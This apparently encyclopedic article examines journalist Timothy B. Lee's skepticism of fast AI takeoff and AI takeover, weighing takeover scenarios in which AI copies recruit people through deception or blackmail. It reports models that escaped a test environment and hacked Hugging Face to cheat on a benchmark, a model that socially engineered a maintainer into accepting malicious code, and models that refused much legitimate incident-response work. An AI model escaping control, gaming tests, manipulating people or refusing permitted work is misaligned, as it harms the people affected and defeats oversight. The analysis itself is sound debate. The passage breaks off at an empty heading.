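# Timothy B. Lee's Understanding AI and his doubts about fast takeoff

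## Who Timothy B. Lee is and what the dispute over fast takeoff is about

Timothy B. Lee is an American technology journalist who writes Understanding AI, a newsletter about how artificial intelligence works and how it is changing the world. He expects AI to keep improving, and he accepts that its developers will have trouble controlling its goals. But he doubts the next step of a widely held argument, which is that a machine much smarter than any human would remake the world within months, or take it over. People in the field call such a sudden change a "fast takeoff".

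Lee came to AI from technology policy. He was a staff writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, before he went to graduate school in computer science at Princeton. There, as Lee recounts in *About Me*, he helped create RECAP, a tool that makes court documents from the federal judiciary's paywalled website available for free. After earning his master's degree in 2010, he worked at the technology site Ars Technica, then the Washington Post and Vox, before returning to Ars in 2017. In 2021 he quit to write newsletters full-time. The first, Full Stack Economics, covered the economy and lasted 18 months. He launched Understanding AI in March 2023.

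Lee made the switch because of ChatGPT. In *About Timothy B. Lee*, he wrote that it surprised him more when he first tried it than self-driving cars had around 2008 or image recognition and voice assistants had in the 2010s. He acknowledged the chatbot errors that much of the commentary in early 2023 focused on, but still called the pace of progress "stunning". In *Understanding AI Helps Separate the Sci From the Fi*, a reviewer for the libertarian magazine Reason, to which Lee occasionally contributes, praised him for covering AI "like a normal newsworthy subject".

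He also hosts a podcast, AI Summer, which he started in January 2025 with the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball left that April to work on AI policy in the Trump White House and came back as co-host for a while in early 2026. On the show, Lee often argues with his guests, many of whom expect far more dramatic change than he does.

The newsletter has one other staff writer, Kai Williams, who has a mathematics degree and spent time in a training program for AI safety researchers. He arrived on a nine-month fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Introducing him in Understanding AI's *Welcome Kai!*, Lee told readers that Tarbell's funders include groups that believe AI threatens human existence, and said he would not change his coverage because of this. Subscriptions have paid for Williams since June 2026. His reports on an OpenAI model that beat top human programmers at a world coding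 competition and on mathematicians facing the prospect that AI will eclipse them are among the newsletter's best-read recent work. The newsletter also publishes guest pieces, so the opinions in it are not always Lee's.

Understanding AI (2026) had around 190,000 readers in March and more than 290,000 in August, and its home page listed over 390,000 subscribers by late November. About 1,000 people answered the March survey, and 27% of them said they were actively involved in developing or deploying AI. In replies to readers that summer, Lee said that less than 1% of the audience paid and that annual revenue was below $215,000, which had to cover two salaries.

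So he began to sell advertising, though his goal in 2023 had been to live entirely on money from readers. He published his rules in August 2026 in *Our advertising principles*. The newsletter labels every ad and takes none from companies it is likely to write about, such as Anthropic, Waymo and Nvidia. Sponsors have no say over topics, cannot see stories early, and cannot advertise on stories about their own industry. If a sponsor is unexpectedly in the news, Lee will disclose the relationship. These rules matter for judging his arguments because Waymo and Anthropic are two of the companies he writes about most. Some of the outside money has come from people on the other side of the debate, including Tarbell and 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours, whose podcast hosts believe that an AI-driven transformation is near, sponsored an episode of AI Summer in November 2026.

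### How he explains the technology

Understanding AI became known for a July 2023 explainer that Lee wrote with Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego. It took more than two months of research and was the newsletter's most popular post when Lee introduced paid subscriptions later that year, according to his post *I just activated paid subscriptions and would love your support*.

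Its subject is the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns to predict the next word of a text. Such a model first has to turn words into numbers. Lee and Trott, in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, introduce this idea with map coordinates, which represent each city as a pair of numbers, degrees north and degrees west. Washington is [38.9, 77], New York is [40.7, 74] and Paris is [48.9, −2.4]. Washington and New York differ by about 2 in the first number and 3 in the second, while Washington and Paris differ by about 10 and 79, so you can tell from the numbers alone which cities are close together.

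A language model represents words the same way, but with many more coordinates. One common scheme represents "cat" with a list of 300 numbers, called a word vector, and the nearest vectors belong to words like "dog", "kitten" and "pet". A neural network learns these positions during training, so nobody has to assign them by hand. For its 2013 word2vec project, Google trained a network on news articles to predict which words occur together, and words with similar meanings ended up close to one another.

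Directions in this space turned out to carry meaning too. Google's researchers took the vector for "biggest", subtracted "big", added "small", and looked for the nearest word:

$$v_{\text{biggest}} - v_{\text{big}} + v_{\text{small}} \approx v_{\text{smallest}}$$

The subtraction gives a vector that leads from an adjective to its superlative, so adding it to "small" gives "smallest". Other vectors lead from a country to its capital, or from a singular to a plural. Because the vectors come from human writing, they also pick up human prejudice. In some models, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "nurse".

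A fixed list of numbers for each word can't separate the two meanings of a word like "bank", which can be a lender or the side of a river, so modern models adjust each word's vector to fit the sentence around it. GPT-3, the 2020 model that Lee and Trott use as their main example, gives each word 12,288 numbers and passes them through 96 layers. In each layer, the network computes two lists for every word, a query describing what information would be relevant to it and a key describing what information it can supply. Where a query and a key match well, the network copies information from one word's vector to the other's. In the phrase "John wants his bank to cash the", this process links "his" to John and gives "bank" its financial meaning. After the last layer, the network uses the final word's vector to predict the next word.

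Lee and Trott then cite an experiment as evidence that this is more than a metaphor. Researchers at Brown University asked a 24-layer version of GPT-2, an earlier model, for the capital of Poland and recorded its best guess after each layer. For the first 15 layers the guess looked random. Then it was "Poland", and from the 20th layer on it was "Warsaw". The researchers found that the 20th layer changed "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a vector that leads from countries to their capitals, much as in the word2vec arithmetic. Adding the same vector to "China" gave "Beijing". When they switched off the part of the layer that added the vector, the model no longer gave the right answer.

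It is a good example of Lee's method, which is to start with a familiar object, explain the mechanism, and then give evidence that the mechanism is real. In the explainer, Lee and Trott also acknowledge how little such work has uncovered. A team at Redwood Research needed 25 pages to explain part of how GPT-2 predicted "Mary" as the next word in a short sentence. Lee and Trott conclude that nobody fully understands how these models work inside, and that finding out will take years, perhaps decades.

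The models have improved a lot since then. The research group METR measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete about half the time, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, that length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024, about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, a 180-fold increase in three years. The last figure is the least certain, because METR's Joel Becker told Lee on AI Summer in March 2026 that the newest models had nearly exhausted the test. Several more generations have come out since, including GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

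### What "fast takeoff" means

*Superintelligence* is an AI system that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This is hard because engineers train these systems without specifying, or even knowing, what goes on inside them, as described in the explainer.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sketches a version in which AI passes some threshold of ability and becomes godlike almost at once. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball instead describes a process that will not happen as one recognizable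 event and that has, in an important sense, already begun. His account fits Clark's evidence that AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies, and increasingly the tests that check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

A *fast takeoff* is a jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, or to a world remade by it, within months or a few years. There is a good deal of disagreement about whether the first outcome would bring the second so quickly. Recursive self-improvement, if it works, speeds up the development of AI software, but factories, hospitals and armies may not change as fast. A person can therefore expect AI to improve rapidly without expecting the rest of the world to keep pace.

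People who expect both argue that AI already does a large part of the work of AI research. Once it does most of that work, they say, each advance will produce better researchers, and because those researchers are software, a company can run as many copies as it has computers for. The systems would soon pass the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think the result could be a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2010s, and Nate Soares expect more. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they guess that a superintelligent system might need less than a week to master the language of DNA, after which it could design organisms to serve as its factories. Because nobody knows how to give such a system the goals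 its makers intend, they think it would use its power against humanity, or without regard for it. Well-informed people take the danger seriously, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really really badly" at 25 percent. Someone can be unsure of some steps in the argument and still think that odds like these call for caution.

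### Three questions, and where Lee stands

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks this outlook into separate claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of the world, and notes that each combines a direction with a speed. (He is not the Williams who works for Lee.) Lee's views are easier to follow with a slightly different division, which asks when superhuman AI will arrive, how fast it will then change the world, and whether it could take control. The answers are largely independent. Someone might expect superhuman AI in two years but think it will take forty more to spread through the economy, or think it is fifty years off but would seize power within a week of its arrival.

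Many skeptics rest their case on the claim that superintelligence is far off. Newport (2026), for example, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that many key inventions would have to come first. He considers recursive self-improvement an old futurist trope. Every jump in what the models can do makes this position harder to defend.

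In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lee calls people who think superintelligence is too distant to worry about "too complacent". He gives no date, but he expects enough progress over the next decade that people should take the question seriously now. He also sees limits in current systems. According to the notes to a February 2026 episode of Lee and Ball's AI Summer, Ball argued that coding agents were close to a digital form of human-level AI. Lee replied that users still supplied crucial guidance on design and that the models struggled to plan over long stretches.

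Yudkowsky and Soares expect the transformation to take months. Lee expects it to take longer, because he thinks much of the knowledge needed to change the physical world comes only from experiments, which are slow however clever the experimenter. In November 2026 he interviewed the journalist Kevin Roose, who believes that human-level AI is already here and that the labs are close to automating their own research. In his notes on the AI Summer episode, Lee answered that automating one part of a process tends to move the bottleneck somewhere else, and that he expects a transition "measured in years rather than months". A three-year transition would still count as a fast takeoff on the definition above, but a thirty-year one would not, so how much he and Roose disagree depends on how many years he has in mind.

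Lee's sharpest disagreement is about control. In his review, he reduces the argument for doom to three claims, which are that people are on course to build superhuman AI, that it will gain great power over the physical world, and that nobody knows how to make it use that power well. Many people inside the industry accept that such a system would be powerful and hope that alignment will make it safe. Lee takes nearly the opposite view. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers cannot train a model to follow human instructions or values predictably, but he calls the claim about power the weakest link, because a rogue system would start with few resources and would face people who have AI advisers of their own.

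Lee concedes that an advanced AI system may not do what anyone wants. If he is wrong to doubt that intelligence converts readily into power, his position is weaker than that of a skeptic who also trusts alignment to work.

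## Could a superintelligent AI take control?

In an *AI takeover*, an AI system gains lasting control over people and physical resources against human wishes. Lee first argued against the idea in 2014, before he started Understanding AI, and has returned to it several times since. Some of his early arguments have weakened with time, and those that remain convincing are mostly about power rather than intelligence.

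### From five reasons to one

The 2014 piece, written for Vox, was partly a reply to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who takes the danger seriously. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarized Lee's five reasons for doubt. Two concerned whether machines would become intelligent at all. Lee doubted that scientists could simulate a human brain, because small errors in modeling its neurons would compound, as errors do in weather forecasts. He also thought that intelligence took more than computing power. He argued that a brilliant English speaker locked in a room with stacks of books about Chinese would never become fluent without talking to Chinese speakers. Language models have since learned fluent Chinese mostly from text, and they were built without simulating a brain.

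His other reasons have held up better. Machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repairs. Robots might take over the repairs, but they would be so complex that they would need more robots to service them, and so on. Lee also thought that relationships matter more than intelligence in gaining power. A plot to take over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people, and he saw no reason why a computer would be better at enlisting them than a human scientist. He also expected intelligence to lose value as it became abundant, which would leave land, energy and minerals as the resources worth having.

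By 2023, AI's dependence on people was central to Lee's doubts about an AI takeover. In *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, published that year in Understanding AI, he wrote that a rogue AI would start out without workers, infrastructure or natural resources, and that few if any robots could fix power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

In his 2025 Understanding AI review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lee no longer disputes that machines may outthink people. Of the book's three claims, he challenges only the one about power over the physical world. The case for doom needs all three, so refuting one would be enough to defeat it. This claim also gets less scrutiny than the other two, because outsiders mostly argue about whether superhuman AI is coming and AI safety researchers mostly work on alignment.

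Lee then uses part of the book's argument against its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that some grown things are too complex for anyone to predict in detail, however clever. Lee agrees, but he points out that living organisms, wars and elections are also too complex to predict in detail. If complexity prevents the people who train AI from predicting what it will do, it should also limit what an AI can do to the world.

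### Why intelligence might not bring power

Lee's historical evidence comes from the Second World War. The physicists of the Manhattan Project made the atomic bomb possible and the mathematicians at Bletchley Park broke German codes, but none of them gained significant political power. Their insights were useless until governments enriched the uranium and intercepted the messages. The gains therefore went to Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, who were less intelligent than Fermi or Turing but never lost control of the war effort.

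The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar case in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

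That last example also supports the other side. One of Patel's readers replied that an AI system could run as thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing the same goals. It would resemble Britain more than Trevithick. The scientists Lee discusses were also a small group who mostly wanted their own governments to win, so their history is weak evidence about what a very large group with other aims could do.

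Lee most disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's chess example, which they use repeatedly to show how a smarter player crushes a weaker one. In chess, both players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a computer to look many moves ahead. The players also start with identical pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would face governments and corporations that already control nearly all the resources.

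A reader of an earlier Understanding AI essay by Lee had already objected to part of this, citing AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the war game StarCraft better than almost all humans. AlphaStar must handle hidden information and far more possible moves than in chess. That weakens the point about visibility but not the point about resources, because StarCraft players also start with equal resources.

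The argument from unpredictability is weaker. Lee is probably right that no system could foresee exactly how a battle or an election will turn out. But generals and campaign managers can't either, and some of them win much more often than others. An AI would need only enough of an advantage to win, which is less than the "God-like" powers that Lee rejects.

### A rogue AI with a trillion dollars

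The most detailed answer to the point about resources came before Lee's 2023 essay. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, if they were as capable as people and very numerous.

His estimate starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Researchers measure computing in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system takes $10^{30}$ FLOP to train and $10^{14}$ FLOP per second to run. If its owner then used the same amount of computing to run copies, it could get

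$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of work out of them. That is about 300 million copies for a year, or more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, which would run more copies. If they had goals of their own, they could recruit human allies through payment, deception or blackmail, and have those allies buy property where the copies could operate safely. From such a headquarters, Karnofsky writes, they could develop enough military technology to overpower civilization.

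When a reader brought this up in the comments on Understanding AI, Lee replied that he had left it out of the essay for lack of space, and that he couldn't see how the AI would complete the last step. He granted the AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers, and asked what it would do next. Almost anywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The AI would have to recruit skilled workers, who would figure out that they were building killer robots, and some of them would tell the government. A deserted Pacific island would first need ports and airports, which might take years to build, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but a global war also requires heavy weapons that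 only larger plants can make.

This argument works well against the robot army but less well against the rest of Karnofsky's scenario, in which the AI systems might instead develop biological weapons, or hack computers around the world until they could disable or control equipment that other people had already built. Neither plan needs a big factory. Karnofsky also expects humans to nominally own the AI headquarters, so to the authorities it might look like a trading firm renting servers. Lee conceded that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not, but he still thought governments would stop any private army long before it became a global threat.

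### Persuading and hiring people

Almost every version of the scenario needs human helpers, and Lee is skeptical that an AI could recruit them, too. In what appears to be his reply to a reader of the earlier essay on Understanding AI, he argued that people are easiest to persuade face to face, by someone they trust, and that text works worst. That would put an AI at a disadvantage, since it starts with no friends and cannot meet anybody.

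Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in a text chat with either an AI or a human, and then rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

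The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

So Lee was wrong, at least for text, when he guessed in 2014 that a computer would be no better than a human scientist at persuading people. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI had no detectable effect on a later decision about donating.

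It also matters whether people want to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A chatbot can't make its users sit through an openly persuasive conversation, so the three researchers think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world.

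This is reassuring about elections, but a takeover would not have to shift average opinion. It would need a limited number of people to sign leases, carry packages or give away passwords, and an AI could pay them. One of Lee's readers pointed out that anyone can earn money from a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. Some helpers might never learn who employed them. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that in a test in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering, without authorization, on the real maintainer of an open-source project to get them to accept malicious code.

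Lee's best reply is that people would detect the attempt. If a stranger keeps asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, he expects the company to notice the pattern and tell them to stop answering. A reader asked whether large organizations have been good at resisting phishing. They haven't, but a conspiracy of thousands is much harder to hide than a small fraud.

### Humans advised by the second-best AI

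Lee observes in the review that a person playing against a chess computer can easily win about half the time by running their own copy and playing the moves it recommends. People facing a rogue AI could likewise get advice from other AI systems. He therefore thinks the question is whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

A superintelligent AI would be unable to take control only if the second-best AI were close behind. Lee expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival labs to catch up within a few months. Some recent evidence fits this prediction. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This problem, an algebraic relative of P versus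 NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The same-day releases suggest that neither company has a large lead in mathematics.

But labs have stronger models that outsiders cannot use. If one of those went rogue, defenders would have to rely on the models available to them, which might be a generation older. A three-month lag is small if models improve steadily, but it could be enormous if recursive self-improvement began. Lee's confidence about control therefore depends partly on his doubts about fast takeoff.

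The advisers also have to be on our side, and Lee's position on this seems inconsistent. He accepts that alignment is unpredictable, yet he expects people to be able to copy a leading model and change its goals, either through its instructions or through *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model to change how it behaves). If one instance goes rogue, he thinks others should be willing to help us.

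The two positions are compatible if training usually works and its failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each adviser has a one in five chance of siding with the rogue system. If five advisers fail independently, the chance that all of them side with it is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five are copies of a single model with the same hidden flaw, the chance is still 1 in 5. Models from rival labs are therefore better protection than copies of the same one. Even then, people would have to work out which advisers to believe. Karnofsky objects that the AI systems might coordinate against humans, in which case a balance of power between companies or governments would not help.

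An incident in July 2026 tested some of this. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased one, with some of their usual safeguards off. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, run and modify. They were trying to get the answers to the test, and they succeeded. Lee covered the story the next day in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help it cheat on a benchmark*, noting that no one had asked the models to do this, "at least not explicitly".

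Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion by the time OpenAI got in touch. Its security team had used AI to go through more than 17,000 log entries, which took hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The AI was GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that GLM 5.2 is considered about as good as GPT-5.5, which would make it weaker than the models behind the attack. The incident comes close to the contest Lee described, and the humans with the weaker AI contained the attack.

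The team had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but those models "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's later report (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Lee worries little about whether people will be able to get help from a good AI in an emergency, but here the best available models refused much of the work, for reasons unrelated to hostility to humans. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a less restricted model, which solved the problem for one company after the incident.

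The incident is also an easy case for the defenders. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, and nothing in its account suggests that their actions were aimed at lasting control. They were caught late, but the harm was limited. A system that planned for the long term might hide better, and if its first successful attack were biological, containing the system afterward would come too late to prevent the harm.

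### Keeping AI away from weapons

Lee thinks a hostile AI could do little without control of physical things, so people should keep that control. In the 2023 comments on Understanding AI, he agreed with a reader that humanity would be in trouble if it put AI in charge of everything and the AI turned against it. He proposed making sure that AI never runs weapons or essential systems such as the power grid. He thought this was a better use of effort than trying to stop anyone from building a hostile AI.

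Another reader thought Lee was asking for much more than he made it sound. The reader compared it to telling someone worried about car accidents never to get into a car, because it would give up a large share of what AI and robots could add to the economy. Solving alignment, the reader argued, would cost less in the long run because people could have both the benefits and the safety. Given his view of alignment, Lee could reply that nobody knows how to solve it reliably, however much they spend. But then he needs his own remedy to work, which means asking companies and armies to turn down systems that would give them an advantage over their rivals.

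The readers tried to design such a rule but quickly found problems. One suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that machines would always need people to maintain them. Another thought it would be enough to require an on-site operator, who could run up to ten robots. The first reader replied that an inspector can see whether a robot is dexterous but can't easily tell whether someone is controlling it over the internet. The same reader added that any country or company willing to cheat would have strong reasons to do so.

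Karnofsky expects people to voluntarily give AI systems control because doing so will be profitable. In his main scenario, AI systems behave well for years while companies and governments put them to work in factories, management and military drones, and they act together only once they can win. Asked why a takeover would have to be fast, Lee answered that his essay was only about whether a fast one was plausible. He was less sure how a slow one would turn out. He admitted that people may not have "the foresight and discipline" to avoid putting AI in charge, but he still thought that arguments about alignment and fast takeoff were the wrong ones to have.

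## How quickly could AI change the world?

Much of Lee's case against an AI takeover depends on there being enough time for rival labs to catch up with a leader, which takes months, and for officials to notice a strange new factory. The forecasters he disagrees with think people may have very little time. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates its own research during 2027 and has a superintelligent system by the end of the year. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, three of them wrote that they expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade. The possibilities they listed include nanofactories and Dyson swarms, vast fleets of satellites that collect energy from the sun. They expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate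 rapidly around the time AI automates AI research.

### How AI research could speed itself up

AI companies have already taken the first steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work has changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents themselves. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and pasting in the results, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit whole files. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic was crediting its model Claude with 80% of the code the company added to its software.

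Agents can also help with training. Much recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that builds these tasks. A company might hire an expert in leveraged buyouts to set up a realistic mock office with documents and spreadsheets and define what counts as success. AI labs buy thousands of these environments. If agents can interview the expert and build the environment, the next model can practice on more kinds of work and then build better environments for its successor.

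The obvious limit is computing power. A lab with a million AI researchers and the same old supply of chips could not test a million ideas at once. The AI 2027 forecasters reply, in a passage that appears in Scene Wiki's *AI 2027*, that smarter researchers get more out of each chip. About half of the growth in AI's effective scale since 2020 has come from better algorithms, and the rest from more computing. Suppose the supply of computing stops growing altogether, but algorithms improve ten times as fast. The overall pace is then

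$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

times what it was before. The weak point in this calculation is the ten. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on those same chips, so a fixed supply could slow down the algorithms too. Still, Nathan Lambert, whose interest in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* is in what might put the brakes on an intelligence explosion, grants that an explosion is the natural conclusion if you extrapolate from conditions inside the labs.

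In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander reports the estimates of Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress. Davidson thinks it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, and less than another year to reach significantly superhuman AI. Alexander used to call this sort of gradual path a slow takeoff, but Davidson persuaded him that continuous progress can still be very fast.

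Assuming that human-level AI arrives this century, Davidson gave about a 10% chance that the transition would take less than three months and about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years, though he warned that these numbers were not robust. His estimate counts the work that AI *could* readily do. An insurance company might keep its claims staff for years after software could replace them. Davidson's three-year estimate and Lee's view that the world changes more slowly could therefore both be right.

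### Would the loop run away?

Lee made his most sweeping statement about self-improvement in June 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job on an OpenAI safety team, had just published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting an intelligence explosion. In *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, Lee (2024) wrote that he did not expect one "this decade—or maybe ever". He was almost as blunt about the AI 2027 scenario. In *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, Lee (2025) wrote that there would be no fast takeoff in 2027, and recommended three articles on the subject instead of writing a full analysis himself.

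An intelligence explosion is a claim about software, so slow factories and cautious regulators can't rule it out. It comes down to a race between two effects. Better AI does more research, but researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. A simple model of this is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

where $A$ is the quality of the AI software, the left-hand side is how quickly it improves, and $k$ and $p$ are constants. If $p$ is exactly 1, quality doubles at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. If $p$ is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes eight and a half months and the one after that takes six. On paper, quality becomes infinite after about three and a half years, though physical limits would step in first. If $p$ is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, and the explosion fizzles out.

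Nobody knows the true value of $p$. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, concluded in August 2026 that runaway growth is harder to reach than earlier models suggested, but that growth could still be faster than exponential. Both can be true because progress can speed up for a while as AI takes over more of the research, then slow down once there is no more work to hand over.

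The best evidence from inside a company came in November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic. According to Salvaggio, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of this acceleration to AI's help with code, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the study, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public.

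Even with those caveats, a doubling is a large effect, and it makes "maybe ever" look much too confident. But it also fits Lee's point to Roose that bottlenecks move. If writing code had been all of Anthropic's work, handing 80% of it to a machine that did it instantly would have made the company five times as fast. It became about twice as fast, which suggests that its researchers now spend their time on other things, such as deciding what to try and waiting for the results. METR also can't tell from a single doubling which of the curves above is right. It would have to see whether the next doubling comes sooner.

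### Why experiments take time

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if the loop does run away, the resulting superintelligence could master biology within a week. They see understanding the language of DNA and RNA as the hard part of engineering living things, and making the tools as comparatively easy. They write that trees are already self-replicating factories that turn air into wood, so a mind that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build living factories of its own.

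In his 2025 review for Understanding AI, Lee answers Yudkowsky and Soares with their own account of evolution. Peacocks have long, colorful tails that make it harder to escape from predators, because early females happened to prefer them and the preference reinforced itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if evolution ran again from a very similar start, the result would be wildly different, and nobody, however clever, could predict the specifics. Lee agrees, and thinks the same must be true of an AI that tries to write a new genome. It could propose a design, but it would have to grow the organism to find out what the design does. He writes that smarter scientists think of better experiments, but even the smartest are regularly surprised by the results.

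One reply is that a superintelligence would design better experiments. It could choose the trial that rules out the most possibilities, as a good doctor orders the test that best tells two diseases apart, and so need far fewer trials.

How much this would help in biology depends on how long each experiment takes. If a project needs several rounds of experiments, one after another, it takes at least the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each. Intelligence can reduce the number of rounds, but it doesn't make cells divide faster. A project that needs 20 rounds of three months each would take five years. Halving the rounds would cut that to two and a half years, and a scientist who got everything right the first time would still need three months.

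To get below that, the AI would have to simulate the experiments instead of running them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a precedent. It often does in minutes what used to take a laboratory months. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over several decades, mostly in laboratories. A new organism is also far more complicated than a single protein, and nobody has a comparable collection of invented organisms to train on.

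Lee has a good case against a one-week takeoff but a weaker one against a takeoff of two or three years, which would still be fast. Real estimates of the speed are hard to find. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests making assumptions about the AI workers, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would take to develop a particular technology. According to Epoch AI, almost nobody is doing this, even though an intelligence explosion might be only a few years away.

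AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, where it has nothing to wait for. Kai Williams talked to 20 mathematicians and reported in Understanding AI in August 2026 that they were grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP came out three months later. Anyone who expected AI to need decades to match the best human minds should change their view. But Lee had already called those people complacent, and his argument is about how quickly the world will change after AI reaches that level.

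Mathematicians don't need cells, patients or permits, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line. No one can check a new genome or a plan to reorganize a hospital that way. Progress in mathematics therefore shows how fast AI moves when thinking is the only bottleneck, and Lee claims that in most of the world it isn't. AI research lies in between, because it needs experiments, but they run on computers and many finish quickly. Lee's argument from slow experiments is therefore weakest for AI research, where the feedback loop of AI improving AI would start.

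### From the laboratory to the street

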